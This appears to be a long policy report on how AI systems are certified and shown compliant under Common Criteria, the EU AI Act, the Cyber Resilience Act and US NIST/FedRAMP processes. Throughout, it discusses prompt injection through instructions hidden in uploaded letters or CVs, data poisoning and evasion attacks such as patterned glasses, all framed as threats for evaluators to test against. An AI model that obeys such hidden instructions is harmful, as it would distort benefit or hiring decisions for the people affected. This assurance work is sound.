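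Each key still consisted of two primes and produced valid signatures, so the chip would have passed a test of whether it generated working keys. An evaluator would have had to question the formula to find the flaw.

The certificates could have helped governments find the affected cards, but the connections were hard to follow. In June 2017 an Austrian organisation reported the problem in a memo that went to all EU member states. The memo named two affected products and the company that had assembled them, but not the chip's manufacturer. Estonia did not realise that its identity cards were vulnerable until early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

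Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the problem through references between certificates. Smartcards often have "composite" certificates, in which the evaluation of a card relies on an earlier evaluation of its chip. Starting from the two products in the memo, the researchers reached more than a hundred certificates. They did not reach the Estonian one, because Estonia's cards used a different chip with the same library. They could find it only by searching for every chip that contained that version of the library. The benefits agency would face the same problem if someone discovered a flaw in a component of its chatbot, so it needs a list of components and versions as well as any certificates.

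Other failures have involved far less mathematics. Patel recalls that researchers defeated a certified device for entering card PINs by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside, a simple attack that the evaluators had not considered.

### Who pays the laboratory

Suppliers choose and pay the laboratories that evaluate their products. A laboratory known for failing products may lose customers to a more lenient one, and the buyers whom a lenient evaluation would harm are not party to the contract. Janovsky and colleagues call this a conflict of interest that encourages laboratories to pass products that ought to fail. They add that confidentiality makes the problem worse, because outsiders cannot repeat tests whose methods and results they cannot see.

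The defence of using private laboratories is that they are supervised. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes them as private companies overseen by "meta-evaluators", who keep their decisions consistent. The laboratory that tested the Vectra Platform, atsec information security AB, held a licence from the Swedish scheme and accreditation from the national accreditation body. A certifier at the state certification body reviewed every version of its reports. A laboratory that approves bad work risks losing its licence and, with it, all its Common Criteria business.

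The history of Vectra's security target suggests that laboratories do ask their customers for changes rather than approve whatever they are sent. The document went through 28 versions between May 2022 and November 2025, and the change log lists feedback from evaluators as the reason for most of the later ones.

The same document lists its authors as Nemko System Sikkerhet, a Norwegian company, and "atsec information security", without specifying which of the atsec group's companies took part. If people from the group helped to write the claims that a sister company then evaluated, a buyer would have reason to ask how the group kept the two jobs apart. This would not be evidence of a biased verdict, since suppliers often hire consultants to write security targets and accredited laboratories have to identify and manage risks to their impartiality.

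Supervision probably works best on the parts of an evaluation that leave a clear record. A certifier can see that a test is missing or that the laboratory used the wrong version, but will find it much harder to tell from a report that an evaluator stopped looking for attacks a week too early. The commercial pressure that critics describe therefore matters most in the vulnerability analysis, where the laboratory has the most discretion.

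Governments or buyers could pay for evaluations instead, but then a public body would have to ration them or fund one for every product a company wanted to sell. Janovsky and colleagues recommend a cheaper reform, in which laboratories would automate at least some tests and publish them with the results. A buyer with a high-risk use can also commission a separate attack test from a laboratory that the supplier did not choose.

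### Can the method cover machine learning?

Patel objects that a Common Criteria claim is usually a list, such as the encryption methods a firewall supports, which the evaluator checks one entry at a time. Nobody can write such a list for a learned model, so Patel considers it unclear what to claim in a functional requirement for a classifier, or how a laboratory would test that claim.

The method suits some of the benefits agency's three claims much better than others. The claim that the chatbot cannot open another claimant's file is an access-control requirement, which evaluators have checked in other products for decades. The claim that a log records every opened file also has many precedents, including one in Vectra's security target.

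The claim about text hidden in uploaded letters is much harder to fit into the Common Criteria. Under the points system, a single successful attack that an evaluator carried out in a day with a laptop could make the chatbot fail at even the lowest level. The agency's claim allows one failure in 100, and evaluators could run the agreed attacks and count the failures. But they must also devise their own attacks for the vulnerability analysis, and the methodology has no rule for deciding how many of those may succeed. If the agency left the claim out, it might get a certificate, but the certificate would not cover hidden text, which is its main worry.

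Biometric products are a partial precedent for AI systems, since they also make errors at a measurable rate. The Common Criteria Portal's *Protection Profiles* includes a 2010 profile for devices that detect fake fingerprints. Evaluators can test such a device with fake fingers made of different materials and count how many it accepts. But making a fake finger takes skill and time, while someone attacking a language model can reword a sentence in seconds and try again, or have another model do it.

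ENISA examined the problem in a feasibility study, described in its slides for an ETSI conference, *European Approach to AI Cybersecurity* (2024). ENISA assessed the risks of example systems and consulted a group that included national governments, the European Commission and standards organisations. In one example, a clinic uses a cloud platform to train a model that detects osteoporosis in X-rays, then sells the tool to other clinics. ENISA suggested using the EUCS, the EU's draft certification scheme for cloud services, for the platform, and listed retraining and the supply chain among the difficulties.

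An ENISA expert, Pascu (2025), presented the preliminary results in the slides *AI and Cybersecurity*. Both the EUCC and the draft cloud scheme would need to be extended to cover AI-specific security measures. The EUCC would need new functional and assurance requirements and protection profiles for AI products, and the cloud scheme would need "extension profiles". Laboratories would need standards for evaluating machine learning. ENISA also saw a need to combine different certifications, which makes sense for the clinic's tool because one company runs the platform and another trains the model.

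Pascu put retraining and continuous learning first among the challenges. A Common Criteria certificate covers one fixed version. If the clinic retrains its model every month on new X-rays, it could replace the model several times before the laboratory finishes evaluating one version. A certificate for the software around the model might last longer, but it would not show how the retrained model responds to a manipulated image.

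Pascu called the results encouraging and stressed that the study was not a certification scheme. ENISA planned to publish the full report in early 2025 but had apparently not done so by December 2026. The public therefore has a list of what the schemes lack, but not the detailed analysis behind it.

### AI products and profiles by late 2026

Some products with AI in their names or advertising already have Common Criteria certificates, including the Vectra Platform and Oracle AI Database 26ai. Sweden certified the Oracle product in December 2025 at EAL2, with an additional requirement on handling flaws. The certificate text in sec-certs' *Oracle AI Database 26ai* (2025) classes the product as a relational database management system and cites the protection profile for databases. A buyer can therefore take the certificate as evidence about an ordinary database's security functions, but not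 about the product's AI features.

There seems to be no certified protection profile for machine learning in general yet, and no certificate that covers prompt injection. ISO is developing ISO/IEC 26160, which would explain how to apply existing assurance requirements and work units to AI and may add a new class of functional requirements. Another ISO project, ISO/IEC 25959, would provide a points table for attacks on deep-learning image recognition, in uses such as face recognition and self-driving cars. The table would help evaluators decide whether an altered stop sign counts as a basic or an advanced attack, but it would not directly cover chatbots.

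A French laboratory, CLR Labs, presented a modular protection profile for machine-learning systems in Rome on 1 October 2026. According to ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), the conference summary of the talk, current practice concentrates on attacking the model itself. The laboratory proposes conventional vulnerability analysis and penetration testing instead, focused on the AI-specific assets in CEN and CENELEC's draft standard.

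Common Criteria evaluation would suit existing laboratories, whose staff already know how to break into servers and steal files. It could reveal whether an outsider can alter the training data or copy the model's parameters. It seems less suited to measuring how often a model obeys a hidden instruction, since that attack can succeed without a break-in. The profile may include a separate module for such attacks, but the summary does not mention one.

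On the same day, ANSSI and the French laboratory company Serma presented a proposal for evaluating products that integrate AI (ICCC, 2026). ANSSI's involvement matters because the agency could try out a new method in its own scheme.

The agency could apply for a certificate without waiting for a profile. The Common Criteria allow the author of a security target to define "extended" requirements that are not in the standard, and Vectra AI did this for several of its encryption requirements. The agency could write a requirement on hidden instructions for its chatbot, but it would also have to propose a way to test it and persuade both the laboratory and the certification body to accept it.

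## Showing compliance under European Union law

Even if a certification body accepted the agency's own requirement on hidden instructions, the certificate might not show that the chatbot complied with EU law. The AI Act has a cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems, and rules on which evidence counts and who has to check it.

### What Article 15 requires

The Act treats a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when it is part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that needs a third-party check under another EU safety law. The second is when its use appears in Annex III, a list of eight areas that includes biometrics, employment and access to public benefits.

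Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. The provider's measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The five kinds of measure in CEN and CENELEC's draft come from this requirement.

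Prompt injection is not on the list, but a hidden instruction in a letter probably counts as evasion, because it is an input designed to make the model err. The general duty of resilience should cover it anyway. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is harder to apply, because a claimant who uploads a doctored letter and a caseworker who misuses the chatbot both have the agency's permission to use it. A court could reasonably hold that neither has permission to change how the chatbot behaves, but the text does not settle the point. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and in the parallel ones for general-purpose models.

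Article 15 of the AI Act sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no way of measuring cybersecurity. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy and cybersecurity that the provider tested for and that users can expect. An employer who buys a CV-scoring tool should therefore find a statement about its resistance to attack in the instructions, but may still have to ask how often hidden text in a CV distorts the score.

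The provider must write technical documentation that shows compliance. According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers inside and outside the EU, whether they sell a system or put one into service. An agency that builds a system for its own staff is therefore a provider.

An agency can also become a provider by turning a general chatbot into a tool that assesses benefit claims. The chatbot's original provider then has to supply documentation, describe known failures and give the agency technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will probably include this in their terms, so the agency should check for it before buying.

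A company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and access it will provide. For the uses in Annex III, this duty applies from 2 December 2027. A breach can then lead to a fine, so the agency will be in a stronger position than in a voluntary Common Criteria evaluation.

### When the duties begin

Article 15 was due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The legislators' reasons included the late arrival of standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

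Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Under this exemption, according to the omnibus's introductory text, a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. For example, a company could sell one copy of a CV-scoring tool in November 2027 and hundreds more to private employers in 2029. An employer buying in 2029 therefore cannot assume that a high-risk system on sale meets Article 15, and should ask when the provider first sold that model.

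### The routes to compliance

A provider can work through these questions in order:

1. Is the system high-risk? If not, Article 15 does not apply.
2. Has the provider followed a harmonised standard on cybersecurity? If so, the law presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.
3. Does the system have a certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme cited in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette? If so, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the certificate covers.
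4. Does the system also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act and meet that act's three conditions? If so, the law deems it to comply with the cybersecurity requirements.
5. If none of these routes is available, can the provider's own analysis and tests show that the system complies?

A provider may combine routes, for instance by using a certificate for access control and its own tests for data poisoning.

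#### A harmonised standard

A European standard becomes a harmonised standard under the AI Act only when the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks whether the finished text accurately reflects the Act. ETSI's EN 304 223 is a European standard, but following it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act unless the Commission cites it in the Journal. If suitable standards are missing, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications", which have the same legal effect as harmonised standards.

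CEN and CENELEC intend prEN 18282 to fill this role for cybersecurity. The draft entered its enquiry, when national standards bodies comment and vote, on 7 May 2026. The enquiry was due to begin by 27 August 2025, according to iTeh's online standards catalogue. The German standards body, DIN (2026), took comments from 15 May to 15 July.

National bodies normally vote again on a revised text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary exception for AI standards. If the enquiry is positive, CEN and CENELEC skip the second vote, publish the standard and leave the comments for the next version. The draft can therefore go straight to publication only if the summer enquiry was positive, and a provider planning around it can ask its national standards body for the result. An undated list from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's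 quality portal, still shows prEN 18282 as under development.

According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus. It could also leave known faults in the first edition. For example, if a national body objected that the draft's exemption for techniques that are "not reasonably attainable" was too loose, the committee could agree and still publish the exemption unchanged. A provider that relied on it would then get the presumption of conformity. Even an imperfect standard, however, would give providers and authorities a common starting point, which they now lack.

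The progress of EN 18286, a related standard on quality management, suggests how long the cybersecurity standard might take. CEN and CENELEC were about to open the enquiry on EN 18286 in late October 2025 and adopted it on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that a Commission decision on it appeared in the Official Journal and that it became applicable on 14 October. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would appear around January 2027, as the catalogue predicts, and the Journal would cite it in about April. The Commission could take longer over a more technical text, but that would still leave several months before December 2027. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, so it creates no presumption about resistance to attack.

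#### A cybersecurity certificate

Under the second paragraph on the European Commission's *Article 42* page, systems certified under the EU's Cybersecurity Act are presumed to comply only with the requirements that the certificate covers, and only if the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference. A certificate with the same scope as the Vectra Platform's would help to show that the login and logging were secure, but not that the AI resisted deception.

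The EUCC, the EU's version of the Common Criteria, was the only cybersecurity certification scheme the Commission had adopted by January 2026. The Commission adopted its rules as a regulation, so they appear in the Official Journal, and a provider could argue that this publication is enough. Even if that argument succeeded, the provider would gain little unless its certificate covered attacks on the learned model.

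Article 42 also accepts a "statement of conformity", which a supplier issues after assessing its own product. The EUCC does not allow these statements, but a future AI scheme might, so a buyer would have to check who did the assessment. The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) says that a scheme's assurance level indicates how thoroughly a product was evaluated but "does not measure the security" of the product.

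ENISA's feasibility study on AI certification did not start the legal procedure for creating a scheme. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA)* (2026) discusses schemes for products, cloud services and 5G networks, and mentions AI only as a technology for which certification could be useful. It is unclear whether the Commission has requested an AI scheme since. If a supplier claims that an AI certificate creates a presumption of conformity, the buyer can ask for the scheme's reference in the Official Journal.

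#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, with or without AI. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system complies with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets three conditions:

- The product meets the essential security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act.
- The manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet that act's requirements too.
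- The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity, the document in which it takes responsibility for compliance, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The condition on the declaration prevents a company from relying on general security measures alone to show compliance with Article 15. Suppose a company sells a face-recognition camera with an encrypted connection and five years of security updates, but anyone wearing a certain pair of patterned glasses can pass as someone else. Encryption and updates would not demonstrate the protection against evasion that Article 15 requires. The company would still have to address attacks on the model, but it could use one set of documents for both laws.

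The omnibus repeated this rule in the AI Act as Article 42(3) to make it easier to find, without changing the relationship between the two laws. The rule does not cover Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness. It probably also does not help an agency that builds a system only for its own caseworkers, because the agency places no product on the market.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 begins to apply to the uses in Annex III. A provider that plans to launch a system in the first week of that month should have other evidence of compliance ready.

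#### "Presumed" and "deemed"

A system that meets a standard or holds a certificate is "presumed" to comply, whereas a system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act is "deemed" to comply. An authority can overturn a presumption by showing that the system does not meet the requirement. "Deemed" normally means that the law treats compliance as settled once the conditions are met, so the authority would have to show that one of them was not.

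Suppose a researcher publishes a design for the patterned glasses. If the company had relied on a harmonised standard, the authority could use the glasses as evidence that the camera did not comply with Article 15, even though the company had followed the standard. If the company had relied on the Cyber Resilience Act, the authority would argue that the declaration never demonstrated the necessary protection. The glasses would support either argument, so the choice of word probably matters less in practice than it might seem.

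Neither word means that a system is guaranteed to be secure. A presumption mainly means that the provider doesn't have to justify its choice of measures from first principles, and an authority that disagrees must produce evidence.

#### What a provider can use now

| Route | Legal effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Presumption, for what the standard covers | None yet for cybersecurity; the catalogue lists prEN 18282 for January 2027 |
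| EU cybersecurity certificate | Presumption, for what the certificate covers | EUCC certificates exist, but seem to offer little on attacks against learned models |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Deemed to comply, if three conditions hold | The act applies in full from 11 December 2027 |
| Provider's own evidence | None; the provider has to make the whole case | Available |

For now, a provider has to rely mainly on its own evidence. It can organise that evidence by the attacks in Article 15 and use the draft standard, prEN 18282, as a checklist. The provider can reuse most of this work if the final standard resembles the draft, and otherwise will still have the test results and can work out what is missing.

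### When a provider may assess itself

Under the AI Act, a notified body is an assessor that a member state has designated to carry out third-party checks. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the rules for when a provider needs one.

For every area of Annex III except biometrics, the provider assesses itself under a procedure called "internal control". It checks its own quality management, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It may use this procedure even if no harmonised standard exists.

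A provider of a biometric system may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. It needs a notified body if neither exists, or if it applied only part of the relevant standard. If the Commission cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body has to assess the restricted part.

When AI is part of a regulated product, the manufacturer shows compliance through the procedure in that product's own law. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid a third-party check by following harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may still do so, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. The product law also determines the procedure if the product falls under Annex III as well, as a medical device that reads patients' emotions might.

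Notified bodies that already check products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in those products, provided their independence and competence for that work have been checked. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The Cyber Resilience Act classes some products as "important" or "critical" and requires stricter checks for many of them. If a product subject to these checks is also a high-risk AI system that its provider could otherwise assess itself, the provider must still follow the stricter procedure for the Act's security requirements. Software that manages a critical communications network might fall into both groups. Its provider could then assess data quality and human oversight itself but might need an outside assessor for security.

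### A face-recognition system

Suppose a company sells a system that identifies banned supporters as they enter a football stadium, in a country where the law allows this. Annex III of the AI Act lists remote biometric identification, so the system is high-risk.

If the company had to complete its assessment today, it would need a notified body. The quality management standard would not change this, because Article 43 concerns the technical requirements for high-risk systems. Cybersecurity is only one of these requirements, and the Luxembourg list also includes drafts on risk management, logging, transparency and human oversight. Even if the Official Journal cites the cybersecurity standard in April 2027, the company could not rely on internal control until standards or common specifications covered the other requirements.

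The company can hire only a notified body designated for its type of system. The European Union's omnibus introduced codes that specify which systems each body may assess. The stadium system needs a body with code AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and probably AIH 0204, for machine learning on images and video. A body designated only for systems that process text could not assess the stadium system, even if it had strong security expertise.

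The notified body examines the company's quality management and technical documentation. It may ask for more tests, or run its own if the company's are unsatisfactory. When other reasonable means have failed, it may demand access to the trained model. The body could therefore try the patterned glasses itself, whereas a buyer would normally see only the company's account of its tests.

If the company made the system for the police, it could not choose the notified body. The market surveillance authority, which monitors systems after they go on sale, would carry out the assessment instead. This removes the commercial pressure on a private assessor to please its client. But the authority might later have to investigate a system it had approved, and could be slow to admit that it had missed something.

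If the company instead built the system on its own general-purpose model and sells it to the stadium, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any compulsory third-party assessment before the sale. The Commission gives the work to a notified body, and the company pays for it.

### A system that assesses benefit claims

Suppose the benefits agency is in an EU country and extends its chatbot to advise caseworkers on whether a claimant qualifies for housing benefit. Annex III lists this use, so the extended chatbot is high-risk, and the agency is its provider.

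The agency carries out the assessment itself, with or without a harmonised standard. Until a cybersecurity standard is cited in the Official Journal, the agency also has to make its own argument that the system complies, because no certificate is likely to cover the main attacks and the Cyber Resilience Act probably does not help.

The agency's existing security claims are no longer enough. The claim about hidden text covers requests for money and bank details, but a claimant might now hide an instruction to recommend approval. The agency needs a claim, supported by evidence, about how often such text changes a recommendation. It also has to address the risk of someone editing the eligibility guidance, which could affect thousands of decisions at once. Caseworkers may catch some bad recommendations, but the agency should not count on this without checking how often they disagree with the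 system.

The written agreement with the model's supplier should give the agency enough information and access to test these claims. If the supplier will not explain what changed in a new version, the agency may be unable to show that its assessment still holds.

If the agency puts the system into service in November 2027, it has until 2 August 2030 to meet Article 15, unless it significantly changes the design before then. If it waits until January 2028, the system must comply from the first day. A cautious agency would do the assessment before launch in either case, because the fraudster with the template letter could attack the system as soon as it is in use.

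No outsider has to examine the system before caseworkers use it. The law requires an independent check of a camera that might wrongly turn away a football supporter, but not of a system that might wrongly stop a disabled person's income. This difference is hard to justify by the size of the possible harm. A better justification is that there may be too few competent assessors to check every system. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other areas of Annex III, but it must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Meanwhile, the agency can choose to hire an independent laboratory.

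### How the EU makes a certification scheme

A certification scheme for AI could give the agency's evidence more legal weight, but making one takes several steps. Once the Commission requests one, ENISA drafts a candidate scheme with a working group of experts and consults other interested parties. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group, which represents the member states, gives an opinion on the candidate. ENISA then sends it to the Commission, which can make it law through an implementing act.

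The European Commission found in its evaluation that the EUCC took 57 months from the start of this procedure to adoption. If the Commission requested an AI scheme in January 2027 and it took as long, the scheme would arrive in October 2031, almost four years after Article 15 starts to apply to the uses in Annex III. The EUCC built on an evaluation method that laboratories had used for decades, whereas an AI scheme would need new tests.

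The evaluation attributes the delays to complicated approvals, unclear responsibilities and a shortage of specialist staff at ENISA. The pandemic forced the drafters to meet online, which slowed them further. Some of the Commission's requests were also very broad, and some areas had no established standards to draw on.

Political disputes delayed the cloud scheme. Governments disagreed over whether it should include data sovereignty requirements, such as keeping data in Europe, and countries and companies outside the EU lobbied against them. Discussions in technical meetings became political. An AI scheme could face similar disputes, since many European systems depend on American models.

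In January 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2019 law. Its proposal, set out in *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), is meant to deliver schemes faster through clearer procedures, better maintenance of existing schemes and more money and staff for ENISA. It would also allow organisations to be certified for their overall "cyber posture", meaning how well they manage their security. Certification would remain voluntary. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the proposal before it can become law.

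Faster procedures would reduce some of the delay, but laboratories would still not know how many hidden instructions a chatbot may obey. A cyber-posture certificate would not settle this either, and would have the same limitation as the supplier's ISO certificates.

### Who should write the technical specifications

Under the 2019 law, a certification scheme should use existing standards where possible. ENISA's task is to monitor standards work and recommend other technical specifications where standards are missing. Its experts took a similar approach in the feasibility study on AI.

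CEN-CENELEC emphasises that its enquiries are open to all national members and stakeholders, and calls the shortened procedure for AI "exceptional and temporary". This is a defence of writing specifications in standards committees, where many countries and companies can object to a requirement before it takes effect. The process is slow, as the late start of the enquiry on prEN 18282 shows. Companies that must follow a standard can also help write it, and may prefer requirements that their products already meet.

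Industry has no single position. Members of the Stakeholder Cybersecurity Certification Group, which advises on EU schemes, told the Commission's evaluators that they were not involved enough. Large companies also wanted ENISA to pay more attention to the private sector's problems. These complaints are about influence over the drafting, and a company could make them whether ENISA or a standards committee did it.

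ENISA seems better placed than a standards committee to publish test methods for attacks on AI quickly, provided it gets the staff, because it does not need every national standards body to agree. The committee is the better body to settle requirements that thousands of providers will have to follow for years. ENISA could therefore issue interim specifications for testing attacks such as instructions hidden in uploaded documents, and withdraw them once a standard covered the same attacks. Laboratories would gain experience with the tests, and the committee could use the results when it chose a pass mark.

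## Government authorisation and national schemes

If the benefits agency belonged to the US federal government, a senior official would have to accept the chatbot's risks in writing before claimants could use it, and the AI Act would not apply. Several other governments rely on advice, auditors' reports or voluntary marks, while China checks chatbots before companies may offer them to the public.

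### How an American agency authorises a system

US federal agencies follow NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). Other organisations may use it voluntarily, and NIST (2024) has written a short guide for small ones. The framework has seven steps:

1. Prepare: the agency decides who is responsible, what belongs to the system and how much risk it can tolerate.
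2. Categorise: it rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do as low, moderate or high.
3. Select: it chooses controls, meaning safeguards such as logging or limits on access, from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53.
4. Implement: its programmers and suppliers put the controls in place and record how they work.
5. Assess: an assessor checks whether the controls work and reports any weaknesses.
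6. Authorise: a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
7. Monitor: staff keep checking the controls after launch.

The highest of the three ratings determines the starting list of controls, which has about 290 entries for a moderate system and 370 for a high one. Some case files contain the addresses of people hiding from violent partners, and NIST's rules put a danger to life in the high category. The chatbot could therefore be rated high, although its programmers might expect a moderate rating because it cannot change a claim or pay anyone. The agency could argue for a lower rating if the case-file system withheld addresses from the chatbot, but it would also have to deal with the addresses in uploaded letters.

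The official who signs is called the authorising official. According to Butler and Douglas's guide for teams that build government software, this person explicitly accepts the risks to the agency's operations and assets, to individuals, to other organisations and to the nation. A deputy may prepare the decision, but the authorising official cannot delegate it.

Most of the chatbot's risk falls on claimants, who have no say. An official who must answer for a leak has some reason to protect them, but may also be under pressure to launch on time and probably knows less about language models than the programmers do. The official can approve the chatbot with conditions, such as a six-month limit and no document uploads.

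### How agencies share an assessment of a cloud service

The chatbot's model runs on the supplier's computers, and dozens of other agencies may want to use the same service. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) spares each agency from having to inspect it separately. The supplier submits a package of evidence about the service, FedRAMP certifies the service, and agencies reuse the package. Under a 2022 law, agencies presume that the package's assessment is adequate, although an agency's head may still demand more.

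Each agency then makes its own decision, one form of which the framework calls an "authorization to use". An agency grants this when it chooses to accept the information in another organisation's package, according to passages of the framework reproduced by Rise8, a software company. For the chatbot, the package might show who at the supplier can read the agency's prompts and how quickly the supplier repairs its servers. The package would not cover the software that the agency wrote, including the account that opens case files.

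FedRAMP now calls its decision a "certification" instead of an "authorization". FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that far too many people, some of them in government, mistook an authorization for "a blanket risk acceptance" covering every agency. FedRAMP has also replaced the labels low, moderate and high with classes, because each agency has to rate its own system.

The new terms came with a faster procedure, FedRAMP 20x, which FedRAMP opened to all cloud providers in June (*Propelling Change*, 2026). Under the rules FedRAMP (2026) published that month, a provider with a sponsoring agency has to obtain that agency's authorisation before it can apply through the older route, Rev5. A provider using 20x can apply without a sponsor. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027.

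Under FedRAMP 20x, providers demonstrate their security mainly through "Key Security Indicators", which measure results, rather than through the written descriptions of safeguards they used before. EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026) reports that an independent assessor must check every indicator each year from January 2027.

Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, gives the position at the start of November:

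| Class | Closest older level | 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|
| A | None; it replaces a preliminary status called FedRAMP Ready | Seven |
| B | Low | 12 from the pilot, including Google's Gemini for Government |
| C | Moderate | Perplexity, the first under the full 2026 rules; ChatGPT and more than a dozen others from the pilot |
| D | High | None |

Nearly 100 more products, including one from Anthropic, had started the process. If the agency gives its chatbot a high rating, it will find no 20x service in the matching class. It could look for a service that reached the high level under Rev5, or wait for Class D, which FedRAMP (2026) expected to offer formally in early 2027.

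Class A requires much less evidence. A provider can apply with a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an accountancy firm describes how the provider's controls worked over several months. Once a federal agency uses the service, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class. An agency could therefore rely on little more than that report during the first year.

### AI services in FedRAMP

In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritising some AI services for review. The criteria in FedRAMP (2025) favour chatbots for routine use by federal workers. A provider had to offer business features such as single sign-on, keep customers' data separate, show demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's chief information officers, sell through a central government contract, and be ready for certification within two months. These criteria determined only which services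 FedRAMP reviewed first, and none concerns prompt injection. The certification that follows is designed for cloud services in general, so a buyer should not read it as a measure of how often a model follows hidden instructions.

The models inside a certified service can also change. In August 2026 OpenAI added its GPT-5.6 models to the version of ChatGPT that FedRAMP had already certified (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). An agency that had tested its chatbot on the previous model would have needed to retest it.

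The government version of ChatGPT is a separate product. It initially lacks some features of the commercial version, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*. A published test of the commercial version may therefore have used a feature that federal workers do not have, such as a connection to outside websites, or missed a setting that they do have.

It is hard to tell how many agencies have formally accepted these services. ChatGPT's entry in FedRAMP's online marketplace has listed a single agency authorisation. Yet Will reports that FedRAMP says products from the 20x pilot are widely used across government, but that it lacks the data to show this. Under the rules that FedRAMP (2026) released for comment in May, agencies are supposed to send in a copy of each authorisation letter. Unless products other than ChatGPT account for nearly all the use, some agencies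 have either not written their letters or not sent them.

FedRAMP's 2026 rules make certification quicker partly by leaving more choices to providers. FedRAMP used to assume that all federal data was sensitive and needed approved encryption. Now the provider documents where it uses such encryption, and the agency decides whether that suits its purpose. A large department has specialists who can do this, but a small agency may look only at the certification class and miss that its conversation logs have weaker protection than its case files.

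### NIST's controls for AI

The SP 800-53 catalogue was written for all kinds of computer systems, so NIST is preparing "overlays" that adapt it to AI. An overlay selects controls for a particular technology, adds guidance and may fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists uses including predictive models, generative models, single AI agents and groups of agents.

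None of the overlays is finished. NIST (2026) published an outline of the predictive AI overlay in January and planned to release full drafts of that overlay and an introductory volume by June. In late October, the renamed project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the outline. The volume on generative AI, which the benefits agency needs, is planned next. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

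The outline assumes that an organisation already uses the controls for a moderate system, which would leave a gap in controls if the agency rated its chatbot high. It is also visibly unfinished, with candidates for inclusion ranging from differential privacy, a mathematical way of hiding individuals in data, to voltage controls for power equipment.

SI-03(08), "Detect Unauthorized Commands", shows how an overlay works and where it can go wrong. In the catalogue, the organisation lists operating system commands that nobody should be able to give and chooses whether the computer will warn staff, record the command or block it. The moderate baseline does not include this control, but the outline adds it for AI systems throughout their life, assuming that the organisation may already have general protection against malicious code.

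One of the outline's two example uses is software that scans CVs and predicts which candidates will succeed, much like the city's recruiting tool. An applicant might upload a file containing a command to copy the tool's database to another computer. The city would apply the control by listing commands that CV-reading software never needs, such as starting another program, and setting the computer to block and record them. An assessor would upload files containing those commands and confirm that none ran and that each appears in the log. NIST wants organisations to notice even commands that cannot run, because an attacker may be using the system's response to plan a better attack.

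The guidance is less convincing where it recommends checking incoming data for commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This can work for operating-system commands, which have a fixed form, but as David C explained, it works badly for a sentence that tells a language model to recommend the applicant. The comparison may do little harm in this overlay because many predictive models do not follow written instructions, but it would matter in the volume on generative AI.

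Under the outline, each organisation sets its own pass mark. Under a separate control on quality metrics, NIST does not expect an organisation to deploy a model that misses the organisation's own targets. The benefits agency could use its limit of one success in 100 attempts with hidden text, but the authorising official would have to judge whether that limit was strict enough.

NIST links each control to attacks in the 2025 edition of its catalogue of attacks on AI. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December. The overlay team will probably have to revise some of the links before it publishes a full draft.

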